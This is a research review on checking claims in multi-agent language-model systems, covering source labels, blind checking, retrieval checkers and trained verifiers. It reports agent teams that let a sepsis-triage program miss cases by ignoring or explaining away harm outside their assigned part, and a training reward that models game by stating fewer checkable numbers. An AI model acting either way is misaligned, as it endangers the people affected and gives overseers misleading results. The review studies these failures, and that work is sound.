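Hand-written roles did worse than both no roles and a single agent on both benchmarks. Writing "Researcher", "Analyst" and "Verifier" into three prompts may therefore not produce a useful division of labour. The comparison used only one set of hand-written roles, so it doesn't show that all such roles are harmful. The gain from learned roles also includes the effect of training, so copying the role instructions into another system's prompts might not reproduce it. Assigning the learned roles wrongly did very badly on MuSiQue but beat having no roles on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which the idea of a good fit between role and agent doesn't explain.

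The learned roles changed behaviour. The Researcher searched in 96.6% of its turns, the Analyst in 85.8% and the Verifier in 61.3%. These differences held when Liu and colleagues changed which agent had which role and who spoke first, so they came from the role rather than the speaking order. These rates do not show whether a Verifier that searches less is a better verifier. Researchers have tested what role instructions contribute more directly, by deleting them from a working team of a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer.

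### Who appears to have made the claim

A checker's prompt describes the checker. The format of a conversation also labels each piece of text as the user's message, a tool's output, a system message or the model's own earlier reasoning. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, call this label a role, but it is neither a function nor a persona, so "source label" is a clearer term.

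Their experiment keeps a false claim identical and changes only its source label:

1. A model works through a problem in arithmetic or logic.
2. The researchers insert a false claim into its reasoning, for example that 5 × 16 = 96. They keep only the problems on which the model carries on without correcting it.
3. They ask the model to audit its reasoning. In some conditions they first repeat the false claim, word for word, as a user's message, a calculator's output or an entry in the system's memory.
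4. Another model judges whether the reply explicitly identifies the claim as wrong.

The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems in each. In ten combinations, at least one label attributing the claim to an outside source significantly raised the rate of explicit correction. The most effective label in each of the ten raised it by 23 to 93 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the false arithmetic when it appeared as part of the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 86.7% of the time when it appeared as a memory entry. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rate rose from 53.3% to 93.3%.

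Repeating a claim also draws attention to it, which could have produced the effect without any help from the label. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues ran further conditions on Qwen2.5-72B's arithmetic:

| Prompt | False claim explicitly rejected |
|---|---|
| Request to audit the reasoning | 16.7% |
| Warning that earlier thoughts may contain errors | 3.3% |
| Warning that the arithmetic may be wrong | 0.0% |
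| Request to restate the intermediate results, then verify | 23.3% |
| Audit request, claim repeated in square brackets | 33.3% |
| Audit request, claim repeated after "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| Audit request, claim repeated between unlabelled tags | 40.0% |
| Audit request, claim repeated as a system memory entry | 70.0% |

Setting the claim apart helped, and the memory label added another 30 points. Repeating the claim inside the model's own reasoning barely helped. General warnings made results worse, which counts against prompts that rely on a suspicious attitude. According to Chen and colleagues, the model needs a distinct claim that it can name and reject, which a vague call for distrust does not provide.

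Making the models point out the error hardly changed the accuracy of their final answers, because they often worked out the right value without mentioning the wrong one. An explicit objection matters more in a written draft, where a false sentence stays until somebody flags it.

The result suggests that a separate checker can help a multi-agent system for a reason unrelated to the checker's persona. The checker receives the draft as a message from outside, even if it is a copy of the model that wrote the draft, so it may challenge a claim that the writer would have let stand. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment covers only arithmetic and logic, and the researchers already knew which claim was false. The experiment also measures only how often the model catches false claims. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require relabeling true claims in the same way and counting how many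 the model rejects.

The effect may also be fading. Models that already flagged most of the errors had little room to improve, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, flagged every error regardless of the label.

One sentence in a prompt can also undo most of the advantage. In a related test, Qwen2.5-72B adopted false claims about 83% of the time when they came from its own reasoning, but at most 3.3% of the time when they came from an outside source. The outside-source rate rose to 70% when the prompt told the model to treat the memory entry as true and not to verify it. A developer who tells a checker that the research agent's notes are already verified may be giving much the same instruction.

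### Diffusion of responsibility

Agents in a team can let through a problem they are able to spot, because each treats it as someone else's job. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, found that teams of agents could behave less safely than one agent running on the same model. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. Their study measures how agents trade safety against other goals and does not measure factual accuracy.

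In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The agents have to decide which goal to miss, because no program can meet both. The test set has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so meeting the safety goal means treating at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment, that averages $1,080 across all 100 patients.

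In one condition a single agent did the whole job, and in the other a project manager split it among eight programmers running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about one for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1. The newer and more capable models had larger gaps on this task, but the study found no such trend across its other tasks.

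Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to two failures. Agents that each build one part may never run the complete program on patient data, so no agent discovers that it misses cases. An agent that does notice the harm may ignore it, explain it away or leave it to others because the harm lies outside its assigned part.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a dedicated reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review the work. Every version required approval before work counted as finished. The researchers also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements closed the gap on the sepsis task. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models.

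The most dependable single change was naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to edit any file. It worked less consistently on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Teams with a safety lead returned to the level of a single agent on all five models when the manager also wrote out the safety requirements before dividing the work. Safety wording alone does not explain this, because the single-agent baseline included some agents whose prompt also stressed safety.

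Telling programmers that they were each personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap, and neither did telling them to report concerns to the manager. A report-writing team could easily have the same weakness if each section has its own verifier but no verifier checks for dates that differ between sections. The equivalent of the safety lead would be one verifier that reads the finished text and can change any sentence in it. This arrangement still needs to be tested on false claims.

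## Checking claims without showing the checker the draft

A verifier that has the writer's draft in its context tends to approve what it reads, which researchers call confirmation bias. Blind checking hides the draft to avoid this. The verifier receives only a question, such as "In what year did the Brooklyn Bridge open?", and a later step compares its answer with the draft.

### Why checkers approve what they read

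Asking a model to confirm its own claim catches few errors. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had ChatGPT answer trivia questions and then asked whether it was sure of each answer. ChatGPT expressed doubt about only 18% of its false claims.

The tendency persists in 2026 models, at least in mathematics. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reasoning models on solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning, for example with an essential step missing. The models recognised between 25% (o1) and 83% (Claude Fable 5) of these solutions as flawed, although each could solve at least 94% of the problems itself. They often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched and approved the solution. GPT-6 Astra credited one solution with an equation that was not there. When the researchers replaced four open-weight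 models' internal activations for the right final answer with those for a wrong one, a substantial share of verdicts flipped, so the answer given in the solution was one cause of the approvals.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that longer reasoning did not reduce the influence of a number mentioned in the prompt, though the test had only five items. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) found that a false note about an earlier verdict could sway judges even when they had used tools to gather the decisive evidence. According to *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), verifiers accept wrong solutions more readily from their own model or a closely related one.

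*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Slanted prompts changed about half of the documents retrieved by a fact-checking system built on Llama 3.1, but its verdicts shifted by at most 4%.

A checker with a fresh context can't see the conversation that produced the draft, but it can still read the draft. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. Reviewers in a fresh session caught 48% of the factual errors, compared with 50% for reviewers in the original session. A second review in the original session did worse overall than a review in a fresh session, but the fresh reviews were in English and the others in Korean, which may have affected the comparison. Clearing the history had no clear benefit over a single review in the original session, and Song did not test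 hiding the draft as well.

### One claim, step by step

Take the false claim from the earlier example that the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1893, when the correct year is 1883. A blind check handles it like this:

1. An agent splits the draft into atomic claims, one of which is "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1893."
2. An agent that can read the draft turns the claim into a question that leaves out the fact at issue: "In what year did the Brooklyn Bridge open?"
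3. A separate call to a model receives the question without the draft and answers it.
4. A program or another agent compares the answer with the claim.
5. If they differ, a reviser corrects or deletes the claim.

The result depends on what the draft contains and what the blind checker answers:

| Year in the draft | Blind answer | Comparison | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 (false) | 1883 | differs | The reviser can correct the year. |
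| 1893 (false) | 1873 | differs | The check catches the error, but the reviser may insert another. |
| 1893 (false) | 1893 | matches | The error passes. |
| 1883 (true) | 1893 | differs | A false alarm may lead the reviser to spoil a true claim. |

In the third row, the writer and checker share a false belief. When they are copies of one model, hiding the draft from the checker cannot expose the error, and their matching answers look like independent confirmation.

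If the checker gives the same false answer as the draft with probability *s*, and the comparison makes no mistakes, the catch rate is 1 − *s*. The false-alarm rate is the checker's own error rate on the facts that the draft got right. Suppose a draft has ten false claims. Six are slips that the model gets right when asked separately, and four are errors it repeats every time. Blind checking then catches at most six. Finding the other four takes other evidence, such as a search result, because further rounds with the same model will repeat the errors.

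The wording of a question can also reveal the draft. "Did the Brooklyn Bridge open in 1893?" contains the draft's claim and encourages the checker to say yes. "How many people crossed the bridge on its opening day in 1893?" asks about something else but still includes the date, so a checker later asked when the bridge opened may copy it.

Blind checking can also miss bad reasoning. Suppose a draft correctly says which of two bridges is older but gets their dates wrong. A checker that independently works out only which bridge is older will confirm the conclusion and miss the wrong dates. The reasoning models in the study by Sun and colleagues made much the same mistake when they solved a problem themselves and compared only the final answer. The checker therefore needs separate questions about the draft's supporting claims.

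### Chain-of-Verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) introduced this procedure. One model, Llama 65B, carried out every step under different prompts, without a search engine or other tools.

The method relies on models knowing more than their long answers suggest. When Llama listed people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were correct. When asked a separate question about each name, such as where that person was born, it answered about 70% correctly. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap suggests that the model had the knowledge to avoid many of the errors in its lists.

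The researchers compared several versions that differ in what the model can see while it answers the check questions. In the table, list scores are the percentage of listed items that are correct, and biography scores are FActScores.

| Version | In view while answering | Lists of people | Lists from Wikipedia categories | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | – | 17 | 12 | 55.9 |
| Joint | The draft and all the questions | 29 | 15 | 60.8 |
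| Two-step | All the questions | 36 | 21 | – |
| Factored | One question | 32 | 22 | 63.7 |
| Factored, with explicit comparison | One question | – | – | 71.4 |

Comparing the joint and two-step versions comes closest to testing the effect of hiding the draft, because the two-step version removes the draft but keeps the questions together. It scored seven points higher on one kind of list and six points higher on the other. However, it also split one prompt into two, and the tests had only 56 and 55 questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

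Hiding the draft accounts for only part of the improvement. On the lists of people, joint checking, which leaves the draft visible, gained 12 points over no checking. On biographies, moving from joint to factored checking added 2.9 points, and an explicit comparison step added another 7.7. In that step, a separate prompt compared each answer with the draft and marked whether they agreed. Without it, the reviser had to find contradictions itself and evidently missed many.

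Much of the gain on lists came from removing names. The two-step version cut the average number of false names per list from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also cut the number of correct names by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, checking removed a smaller share of the correct facts. With explicit comparison, the average number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages by the scores shows that unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

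When the model answered each question separately, open questions scored 22% on the category lists and yes-or-no questions scored 19%. In the joint version both types scored the same, as one would expect if the draft had already revealed the claim. Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT agreed with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether the claim was right or wrong.

The model's own knowledge limits Chain-of-Verification. With this method, Llama beat PerplexityAI on biographies overall, but PerplexityAI, which had a search engine, did better on the rarest facts.

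A later detector, described in *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), asks the model again about the key facts in a text, compares the answers, and then tests how confidently the model produced them. The confidence test improved detection scores by up to 18%. It could help when two answers match only because the model made the same guess twice, but both tests would miss a false answer that the model repeats with high confidence.

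### Cross-examination with the claim in view

*LM vs LM* also uses questions but does not hide the claim. An examiner agent receives a claim and questions the agent that made it, the examinee. The prompt tells the examinee that the questions concern its claim. The examiner can ask follow-up questions over several turns to look for contradictions, and then gives a verdict.

With ChatGPT in both roles and a majority vote over three examinations, the method rejected 81% of false trivia claims, compared with 18% when the model was asked whether it was sure. The published figures imply that it also rejected about 4% of true claims. The claim stays in view throughout, so blinding can't explain the improvement. Asking specific questions seems to help by itself, which fits the gains from the joint version of Chain-of-Verification.

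The failures resemble the shared-belief case. Cohen and colleagues read a sample of the examinations where the examiner accepted a false claim, and in about 80% of them the examinee had given at least one wrong answer. In one, the examinee had claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, and it answered eight again when asked how many there are (an octahedron has six vertices and eight faces). The researchers suggest that the model may hold sets of false facts that agree with one another, so the examiner finds no contradiction. The examinee could also see its claim, so it may have been repeating it.

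### MARCH: blind checking as a training signal

Chain-of-Verification leaves the model unchanged and adds extra model calls each time it is used. *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses blind checking to train the writer. The method is for systems that answer from retrieved documents, so it targets faithfulness errors.

One model plays three roles under three prompts:

1. The Solver receives the user's question and the retrieved documents, and writes an answer.
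2. The Proposer receives the Solver's answer. For every important number in it, the Proposer writes a question and records the number as the Solver's answer to that question.
3. The Checker receives the questions and the documents, without the Solver's text or the recorded numbers. It must cite its evidence and then give a number or reply "Cannot answer". It does this several times, and the majority answer counts.

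Let *a*ᵢ be the Solver's answer to question *i* and *â*ᵢ the Checker's. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i = \hat{a}_i \text{ for every } i \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A single mismatch therefore reduces the reward as much as ten do. Training uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce highly rewarded outputs more often. In joint training, the Solver's and Checker's texts both receive this reward and are used to update the shared model. The Proposer isn't trained directly, but its behaviour can change because it uses the same parameters.

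The restriction to numbers leaves much of an answer unchecked. In one published example, the Solver writes seven headed sections about a form of parkinsonism found in Guadeloupe. The Proposer writes five questions, all about percentages, such as the percentage of patients who have a particular sleep disorder. It writes none about the statements that the disease resists a standard drug and that patients show brain atrophy.

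Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions and documents, without reference answers. They trained one version on 4,721 biomedical questions and another on 9,000 general questions that each require several facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that a larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged to be consistent with the evidence.

| Test | Before training | Biomedical training | General training |
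|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth and FaithBench, average | 55.2 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.1 | 85.2 | 80.1 |

These gains are large for a small model and extend to subjects and tasks that the training did not cover. They may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers saved many versions during training and reported the one with the best average on the test benchmarks. The paper also gives two starting scores for one RAGTruth task, 48.7% and 28.7%. The average of 55.2% uses the higher score, so the discrepancy doesn't exaggerate the gain.

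Training the Checker as well as the Solver gave mixed results on faithfulness. On FACTS Grounding, it raised the score from 77.1% to 81.5% with biomedical training data but lowered it from 80.1% to 76.6% with general data. The 80.1% in the table above matches a version that trained only the Solver. On RAGTruth, training the Checker helped somewhat when the training data was biomedical and hardly at all when it was general.

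Accuracy improved more clearly on questions that require several facts. Across three benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 19.3% to 31.6% when general training updated only the Solver, and to 37.8% when it also updated the Checker. Practice at finding facts in documents probably explains part of the improvement, since the Checker's task is a form of question answering.

MARCH does not isolate the effect of hiding the Solver's answer from the Checker. That would take a second training run with the same questions, documents and reward, in which the Checker could read the answer. Without that comparison, the gains could come mainly from rewarding agreement with the documents. Evidence on confirmation bias makes it plausible that a Checker would approve too much if it could read the answer, but MARCH doesn't measure this.

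As described, the tests also do not use a Checker when the trained model answers questions. The model receives a question and documents and writes its answer, much as the Solver did in training. The results therefore show that training with a checker can produce a model that writes more faithful answers, but they do not measure how many errors the Checker would catch in a working system.

One weakness of the reward is that it favours saying less. If each number has a 95% chance of matching, independently of the others, an answer with five numbers avoids the penalty 77% of the time, and one with twenty only 36% of the time. Li and colleagues acknowledge this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the designers wanted. The number of questions per answer fell during training, and fell faster when the Checker was trained too. Telling the Proposer to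 write at least three questions largely stopped the decline, but the Solver can still replace a figure with a vague phrase such as "many patients", which would give the Proposer nothing to ask about.

The other weakness is that the reward measures whether the answers agree, not whether they are true. If the Solver and Checker misread the same table in the same way, both receive 0, and training reinforces the misreading. Hiding the Solver's number stops the Checker from copying it, but both can still make the same mistake.

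Li and colleagues also tested a milder reward based on the share of mismatched claims. The all-or-nothing version did better, averaging 61.3% compared with 55.5% across seven tests of faithfulness and accuracy. A single unsupported number can make a financial or medical answer misleading, so a strict rule makes sense in those fields. It is less useful for long reports, because almost every draft would contain at least one mismatch and receive the same penalty as a draft full of errors.

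### VeriFY: training one model to question itself

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, train a model to check its own answer and to abstain if the check fails. Their method, VeriFY, works on short factual questions and uses no documents. They build each training example as follows:

1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A larger model writes a related check question, for example by rephrasing the original.
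3. The model answers the check question without seeing its first answer.
4. The model answers the original question again, this time with the check question and its answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the first and second answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if they don't, it ends with an abstention.

Training on these examples could teach the model their wrong answers, so the researchers keep those answers in the text but don't train the model to produce them.

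After training, the model writes the whole sequence in a single response. VeriFY therefore needs no second agent, but the model's first answer is in its context when it answers the check question. In this respect, VeriFY is closer to the joint version of Chain-of-Verification than to a blind check.

Gemma-2-9B originally answered 77.0% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA correctly and 22.0% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The table compares VeriFY with two alternatives.

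| Method, Gemma-2-9B | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Training to refuse questions it had got wrong | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 |
| Abstaining when several sampled answers disagree | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 |
| VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 15.3 |

VeriFY cut wrong answers by more than half and lost few correct ones. On this model, it did only slightly better than comparing sampled answers, but that method needs several calls per question. On some smaller models, the sampling method abstained far too often. With Qwen2.5-3B, for example, it answered only 14.8% of questions correctly, compared with 52.2% for VeriFY.

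The ability to abstain did not transfer well between model families. Gemma-2-9B abstained on only about 1.5% of questions after training on examples made with a Qwen model, compared with 15.3% after training on examples made with Gemma itself. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that model families represent uncertainty differently. A team that trains a checker this way may have to rebuild the training data when it switches to a model from another family.

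VeriFY's training data also leave out cases in which the model gives a wrong answer and then confirms it. The researchers keep an example only if the first answer is right and the second agrees with it, or if the first is wrong and the second disagrees. The model therefore never practises abstaining when its check repeats the error. If it has wrongly learned that the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1893, it can answer 1893, get the same year from its own check question, and present it as verified.

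## Checking claims against sources, tools and calculations

A verifier needs evidence from outside the model to expose a false belief that it shares with the writer. It might look the claim up in a document, run a program or recompute a figure.

Even when the writer has the evidence for a claim, it sometimes misreports it. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that opened the abstract of a paper on image captioning. The abstract gives an improvement of 2.8% on a standard score, but the agent reported 6.2%. A verifier caught the error by checking the record of what the agent had seen. Readers without that record would have had no reason to doubt the figure, since 6.2% is as plausible as 2.8%.

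### From a claim to a verdict

A check against sources usually takes four steps:

1. The software takes one atomic claim and turns it into a search query, or selects from the documents the writer used.
2. The search returns a few passages.
3. A verifier compares the claim with the passages and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".
4. The system keeps, corrects, deletes or marks the claim, or searches again.

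Many systems choose passages by similarity. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts on the same subject get similar numbers. This finds relevant passages with little computation but is a poor way to check a claim, because "The bridge opened in 1883" and "The bridge opened in 1893" have nearly the same embedding. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) tested similarity matching between agents' claims and the output of their tools. It caught 52% of the errors the researchers had inserted and raised false alarms on 18% of clean cases. Asking the model the same question twice caught 45% of the errors, with false alarms on 12% of clean cases. The paper's proposed system also has software sign a record of every tool call, so an agent that invents a search result has no valid receipt for it.

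The verdict depends on the passage as well as the claim. Take again the false claim that the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1893:

| What the search returns | Verdict | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An encyclopedia entry with the year 1883 | contradicted | The reviser corrects the year. |
| An article on the bridge's cables | not found | The system searches again, or deletes or marks the claim. |
| A travel site with the year misprinted as 1893 | supported | The error passes, now with a citation. |

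"Not found" is the hardest verdict to act on. Suppose a draft has 100 claims, ten of them false, and the search finds a relevant passage for 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones. If the verifier reads every passage correctly, the reviser can correct eight false claims. That leaves 20 claims without evidence, 18 of them true. Deleting all 20 would remove the last two errors but also the 18 true claims, while keeping them would leave 2% of the draft's claims false.

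False claims probably turn up in the "not found" group more often than true ones, because nobody writes articles to refute claims a model has just made up. For example, no encyclopedia contains a denial that the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger". A system that acts only on claims its sources contradict will let such inventions through.

The reported hallucination rate also depends on how unverifiable claims are counted. Of the 85,022 claims checked in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), 77,293 were supported, 5,540 were hallucinated and 2,189 could not be verified for lack of evidence. The hallucination rate is 6.5% if the unverifiable claims are not counted as hallucinated and 9.1% if they are.

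### Giving the critic a search engine

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of giving a critic outside evidence. It uses the usual loop of draft, criticism and revision, but the critic can search Google. For each query, the software opens the top result and extracts up to 400 characters around the matching text. The critic uses this text to describe any problem with the answer, and the same model then writes a new one. The loop runs for at most three rounds.

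Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without the search engine, to separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of the criticism. The prompt stayed the same, but the model had to write the "search results" itself. The table shows accuracy, not hallucinated claims, as the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the correct one on 500 questions from each of three sets.

| Method | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
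|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Criticism with made-up evidence | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Criticism with Google | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
| Majority vote over ten answers, no search | 52.6 | 75.4 | 35.8 |

When models criticised their answers, using real evidence rather than made-up evidence raised scores by about seven points on AmbigNQ and HotpotQA but by less than two on TriviaQA. ChatGPT could already answer most TriviaQA questions, and a simple vote among answers did just as well there as real evidence. When text-davinci-003, an older model, criticised its AmbigNQ answers, its score fell 2.2 points with made-up evidence and rose 5.8 with evidence from Google.

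When ChatGPT instead used the search engine while writing its answer, it scored 52.0, 63.7 and 39.1 on the three sets. Answering from memory and then searching to check the answer did better, especially on TriviaQA. Checking the answers written with search raised the first two scores to 60.4 and 75.5 but lowered the third to 37.9.

SAFE, a search-based evaluator from 2024, applied the same idea to long answers by splitting them into individual facts and searching for each one. It was designed to score texts rather than repair them, but a verifier in a multi-agent system can work the same way.

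*VeriSim* (2026), which describes software that simulates patients for testing medical AI, comes closer to measuring hallucinated claims. A verifier checks what the simulated patient says. Without a verifier, the hallucination rate was 24.2%. A verifier that relied on its prompt alone lowered the rate to 17.8%, and one that also retrieved entries from UMLS, a medical knowledge base, lowered it to 6.7%. This last reduction was possible even though the writer and verifier ran on the same base model, but it depended on a good reference work, which many subjects lack.

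Checking claims against sources does not guarantee a measurable gain in accuracy. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) compared a verifier that tied each claim to a source snippet with a self-critique loop. The share of hallucinated claims was 21.7% with the verifier and 25.9% with the loop, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Deciding which evidence to trust

A web search returns official records and careless copies side by side. Haque, Mehdi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval*, deal with this by searching in stages:

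1. The model answers from memory, and a critic scores its claims. If the score is high enough, the system returns the answer without searching.
2. Otherwise, the software identifies the subject of the question and searches a set of trusted sources for that subject.
3. A grader discards irrelevant documents. If none remain, the system searches the open web.
4. The model writes a new answer from the remaining documents, and a verifier checks each of its claims against them.
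5. If the claims lack support, the system tries the next tier. When both tiers have failed, it apologises instead of answering.

The shortcut in step 1 saves time, but a confident false belief can leave through it before any search takes place.

Haque and colleagues ran the system on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and had a larger model compare the system's answers with Llama's unaided answers. The larger model preferred the system's answer on 83.7% of questions about who held a position at a given date, but on only 50.0% of general questions, with most of the remaining general questions judged ties. Across the five tests, the retrieved documents did not support 13.6% to 33.1% of the system's claims, excluding correct refusals. Unaided Llama had no retrieved documents and therefore no comparable rate, so the study can't show how many false claims the system removed.

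Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, weights evidence by kind. The method is for teams of agents that investigate computer failures, where a report may mix "processor use passed 95%", read from a monitoring tool, with "this probably caused the delay", which an agent inferred. Each claim gets a weight according to its basis, with tool readings near 1 and inferences lower. A judge model then sorts the claims into four groups: grounded (G), ungrounded (U), contradicted (X) and complementary (K). A complementary claim adds a compatible perspective that no other claim covers. If W is the total weight of a group, the report's score is

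$$S = \frac{W(G) + W(K)}{W(G) + W(U) + \rho W(X) + W(K)}$$

The report goes forward if the score is 0.80 or above. If the score is between 0.65 and 0.80, an agent rewrites the summary from the existing evidence. If it is below 0.65, the system plans new investigations. Separating the last two actions makes sense because rewriting takes one model call and a new investigation may take many.

The parameter ρ lies between 0 and 1, and the tests used 0.5. At that value, a report scores higher when the sources contradict some of its claims than when they provide no evidence for those claims. Suppose a report has ten claims of equal weight. If seven are grounded and three are ungrounded, it scores 0.70 and goes back for rewriting. If the sources instead contradict those three claims, it scores 7/8.5, or 0.82, and goes forward unchanged. To make contradictions count more heavily than missing evidence,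 a developer would have to set ρ above 1, which the method does not allow.

Kamelhar tested the scoring on FEVER, a set of claims that people have checked against Wikipedia and labelled as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The judges recognised few of the refuted claims: 31% for GPT-5.4, 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 6% for Claude Opus 4.7, which judged a larger sample. The search collection contained the claims themselves alongside the Wikipedia sentences, so a search could return a false claim as evidence for itself unless the software filtered it out, which might explain part of the poor result.

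Of the claims that lacked enough information, Opus labelled 44% "complementary", which counts as support in the score. Treating complementary claims as ungrounded cut the number of claims that went forward from 100 to 18 out of 200. Kamelhar presents the drop as evidence that the category is valuable, but it could equally mean that the category lets unsupported claims through. Weighting claims by kind of evidence made no difference in these tests, because each item had only one claim and so nothing to weigh it against.

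### Agents that add citations

Some research products assign citation to a separate agent. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes Claude's Research feature, in which one agent plans the work and creates others that search in parallel. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* includes citation agents in the same design. According to ZenML's *Building a multi-agent research system for complex information tasks*, the citation agent goes through the research documents and the report to find specific source locations.

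Placing a citation and testing a claim are separate tasks. An agent that must cite a source for every sentence may choose the closest passage on the subject even if it doesn't support the sentence, and the citation then makes a weak claim look stronger. The agent must be able to report that no passage supports the sentence, and another agent must act on that report.

Dogfood Lab's *The verification gate* divides the check on each citation into two steps. First, the software fetches the source to confirm that it exists and has the stated title, authors and year, rather than letting a model answer from memory. A verifier then checks whether the source contains the finding attributed to it. A history of the Brooklyn Bridge that never mentions the crowd on opening day would pass the first step if cited for the size of that crowd, but it should fail the second.

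Citations become harder to check when agents summarise one another's summaries, because the final sentence may not resemble anything in the original documents. Microsoft's *VeriTrail* presents a method that traces a supported claim back through the intermediate texts to its source. For an unsupported claim, the method looks for the step where the error probably entered, so that a developer knows which agent to fix.

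### Recalculating a spreadsheet

A program can check some claims without a source document, by computing the answer or comparing a figure with the one another agent passed on. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, examines such a check in Leni, a commercial AI analyst. Dastidar founded and runs the company that makes Leni, so the test isn't independent, though the paper is unusually open about what the test can't establish.

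The loop handles spreadsheet tasks as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 edits the spreadsheet and saves it. The code library it uses writes formulas without computing them, so the model doesn't see their results.
2. LibreOffice, an ordinary office program, recalculates every formula.
3. Separate code reads the resulting values.
4. A small model, trained for this job, compares the values with the user's request and flags any discrepancy.
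5. Opus fixes what the small model flagged, and the small model checks again. The loop runs at most twice.

The recalculation is deterministic, meaning that the same spreadsheet always gives the same values. The comparison in step 4 is still a model's judgement.

On 400 tasks from a public benchmark, Opus alone got 80.25% right, counting a task as right only if every cell in the answer area was correct. Leni's prompts and other software raised accuracy to 89.75%, and adding the recalculation loop raised it to 91.25%. The loop therefore accounted for only 1.5 of the 11 percentage points gained.

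The loop ran on 397 of the tasks:

| | Spreadsheet right | Spreadsheet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier approved it | 357 | 32 |
| Verifier flagged it | 0 | 8, of which 6 repaired |

The checker's catch rate was 20%, its repair rate 75% and its false-alarm rate zero. The share of wrong spreadsheets falls from 10.1% to 8.6%, according to the formula for one round of checking. Because this checker raises no false alarms, it is safer to use than many that catch more errors.

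The true false-alarm rate may not be zero, and Dastidar puts its upper bound at about 1%. The table may also omit some changes that the loop caused, because Opus changed its output and entered a second round on 26 tasks, many more than the eight that the verifier flagged. Dastidar has not yet traced whether the 32 missed errors came from the comparison, the recalculation or a misreading of the task.

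When Dastidar had Opus check its own spreadsheets in place of the small model, the number of tasks rescued fell from six to two. In a separate test with questions about made-up concepts, a similar swap lowered the rate of correct rejections by 4 to 5 points. Dastidar concludes that the loop's value comes from an independent, specialised observer.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference was four spreadsheets out of 400, or one percentage point, and it came from single runs of a system whose results can vary by about three points between runs. Unlike Opus, the small model had not written the spreadsheet and had special training for the comparison. Dastidar notes that the experiment did not test a strong general model from another company as the checker, which would have separated these two explanations.

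### The Semantic Grounding Index

Prose has no formulas to recalculate. Marin (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, proposes a deterministic check for it that asks no language model for a verdict. An embedding can be treated as a direction in space, so the angle between two embeddings measures how far apart their subjects are. If θ is this angle, then for a question q, a source c and a response r,

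$$\text{SGI} = \frac{\theta(r, q)}{\theta(r, c)}$$

A response that takes its content from the source should be closer to the source than to the question, which gives an index above 1. For example, a response 60 degrees from the question and 40 from the source has an index of 60/40, or 1.5. A response that mostly repeats the question might be 30 degrees from the question and 60 from the source, for an index of 30/60, or 0.5.

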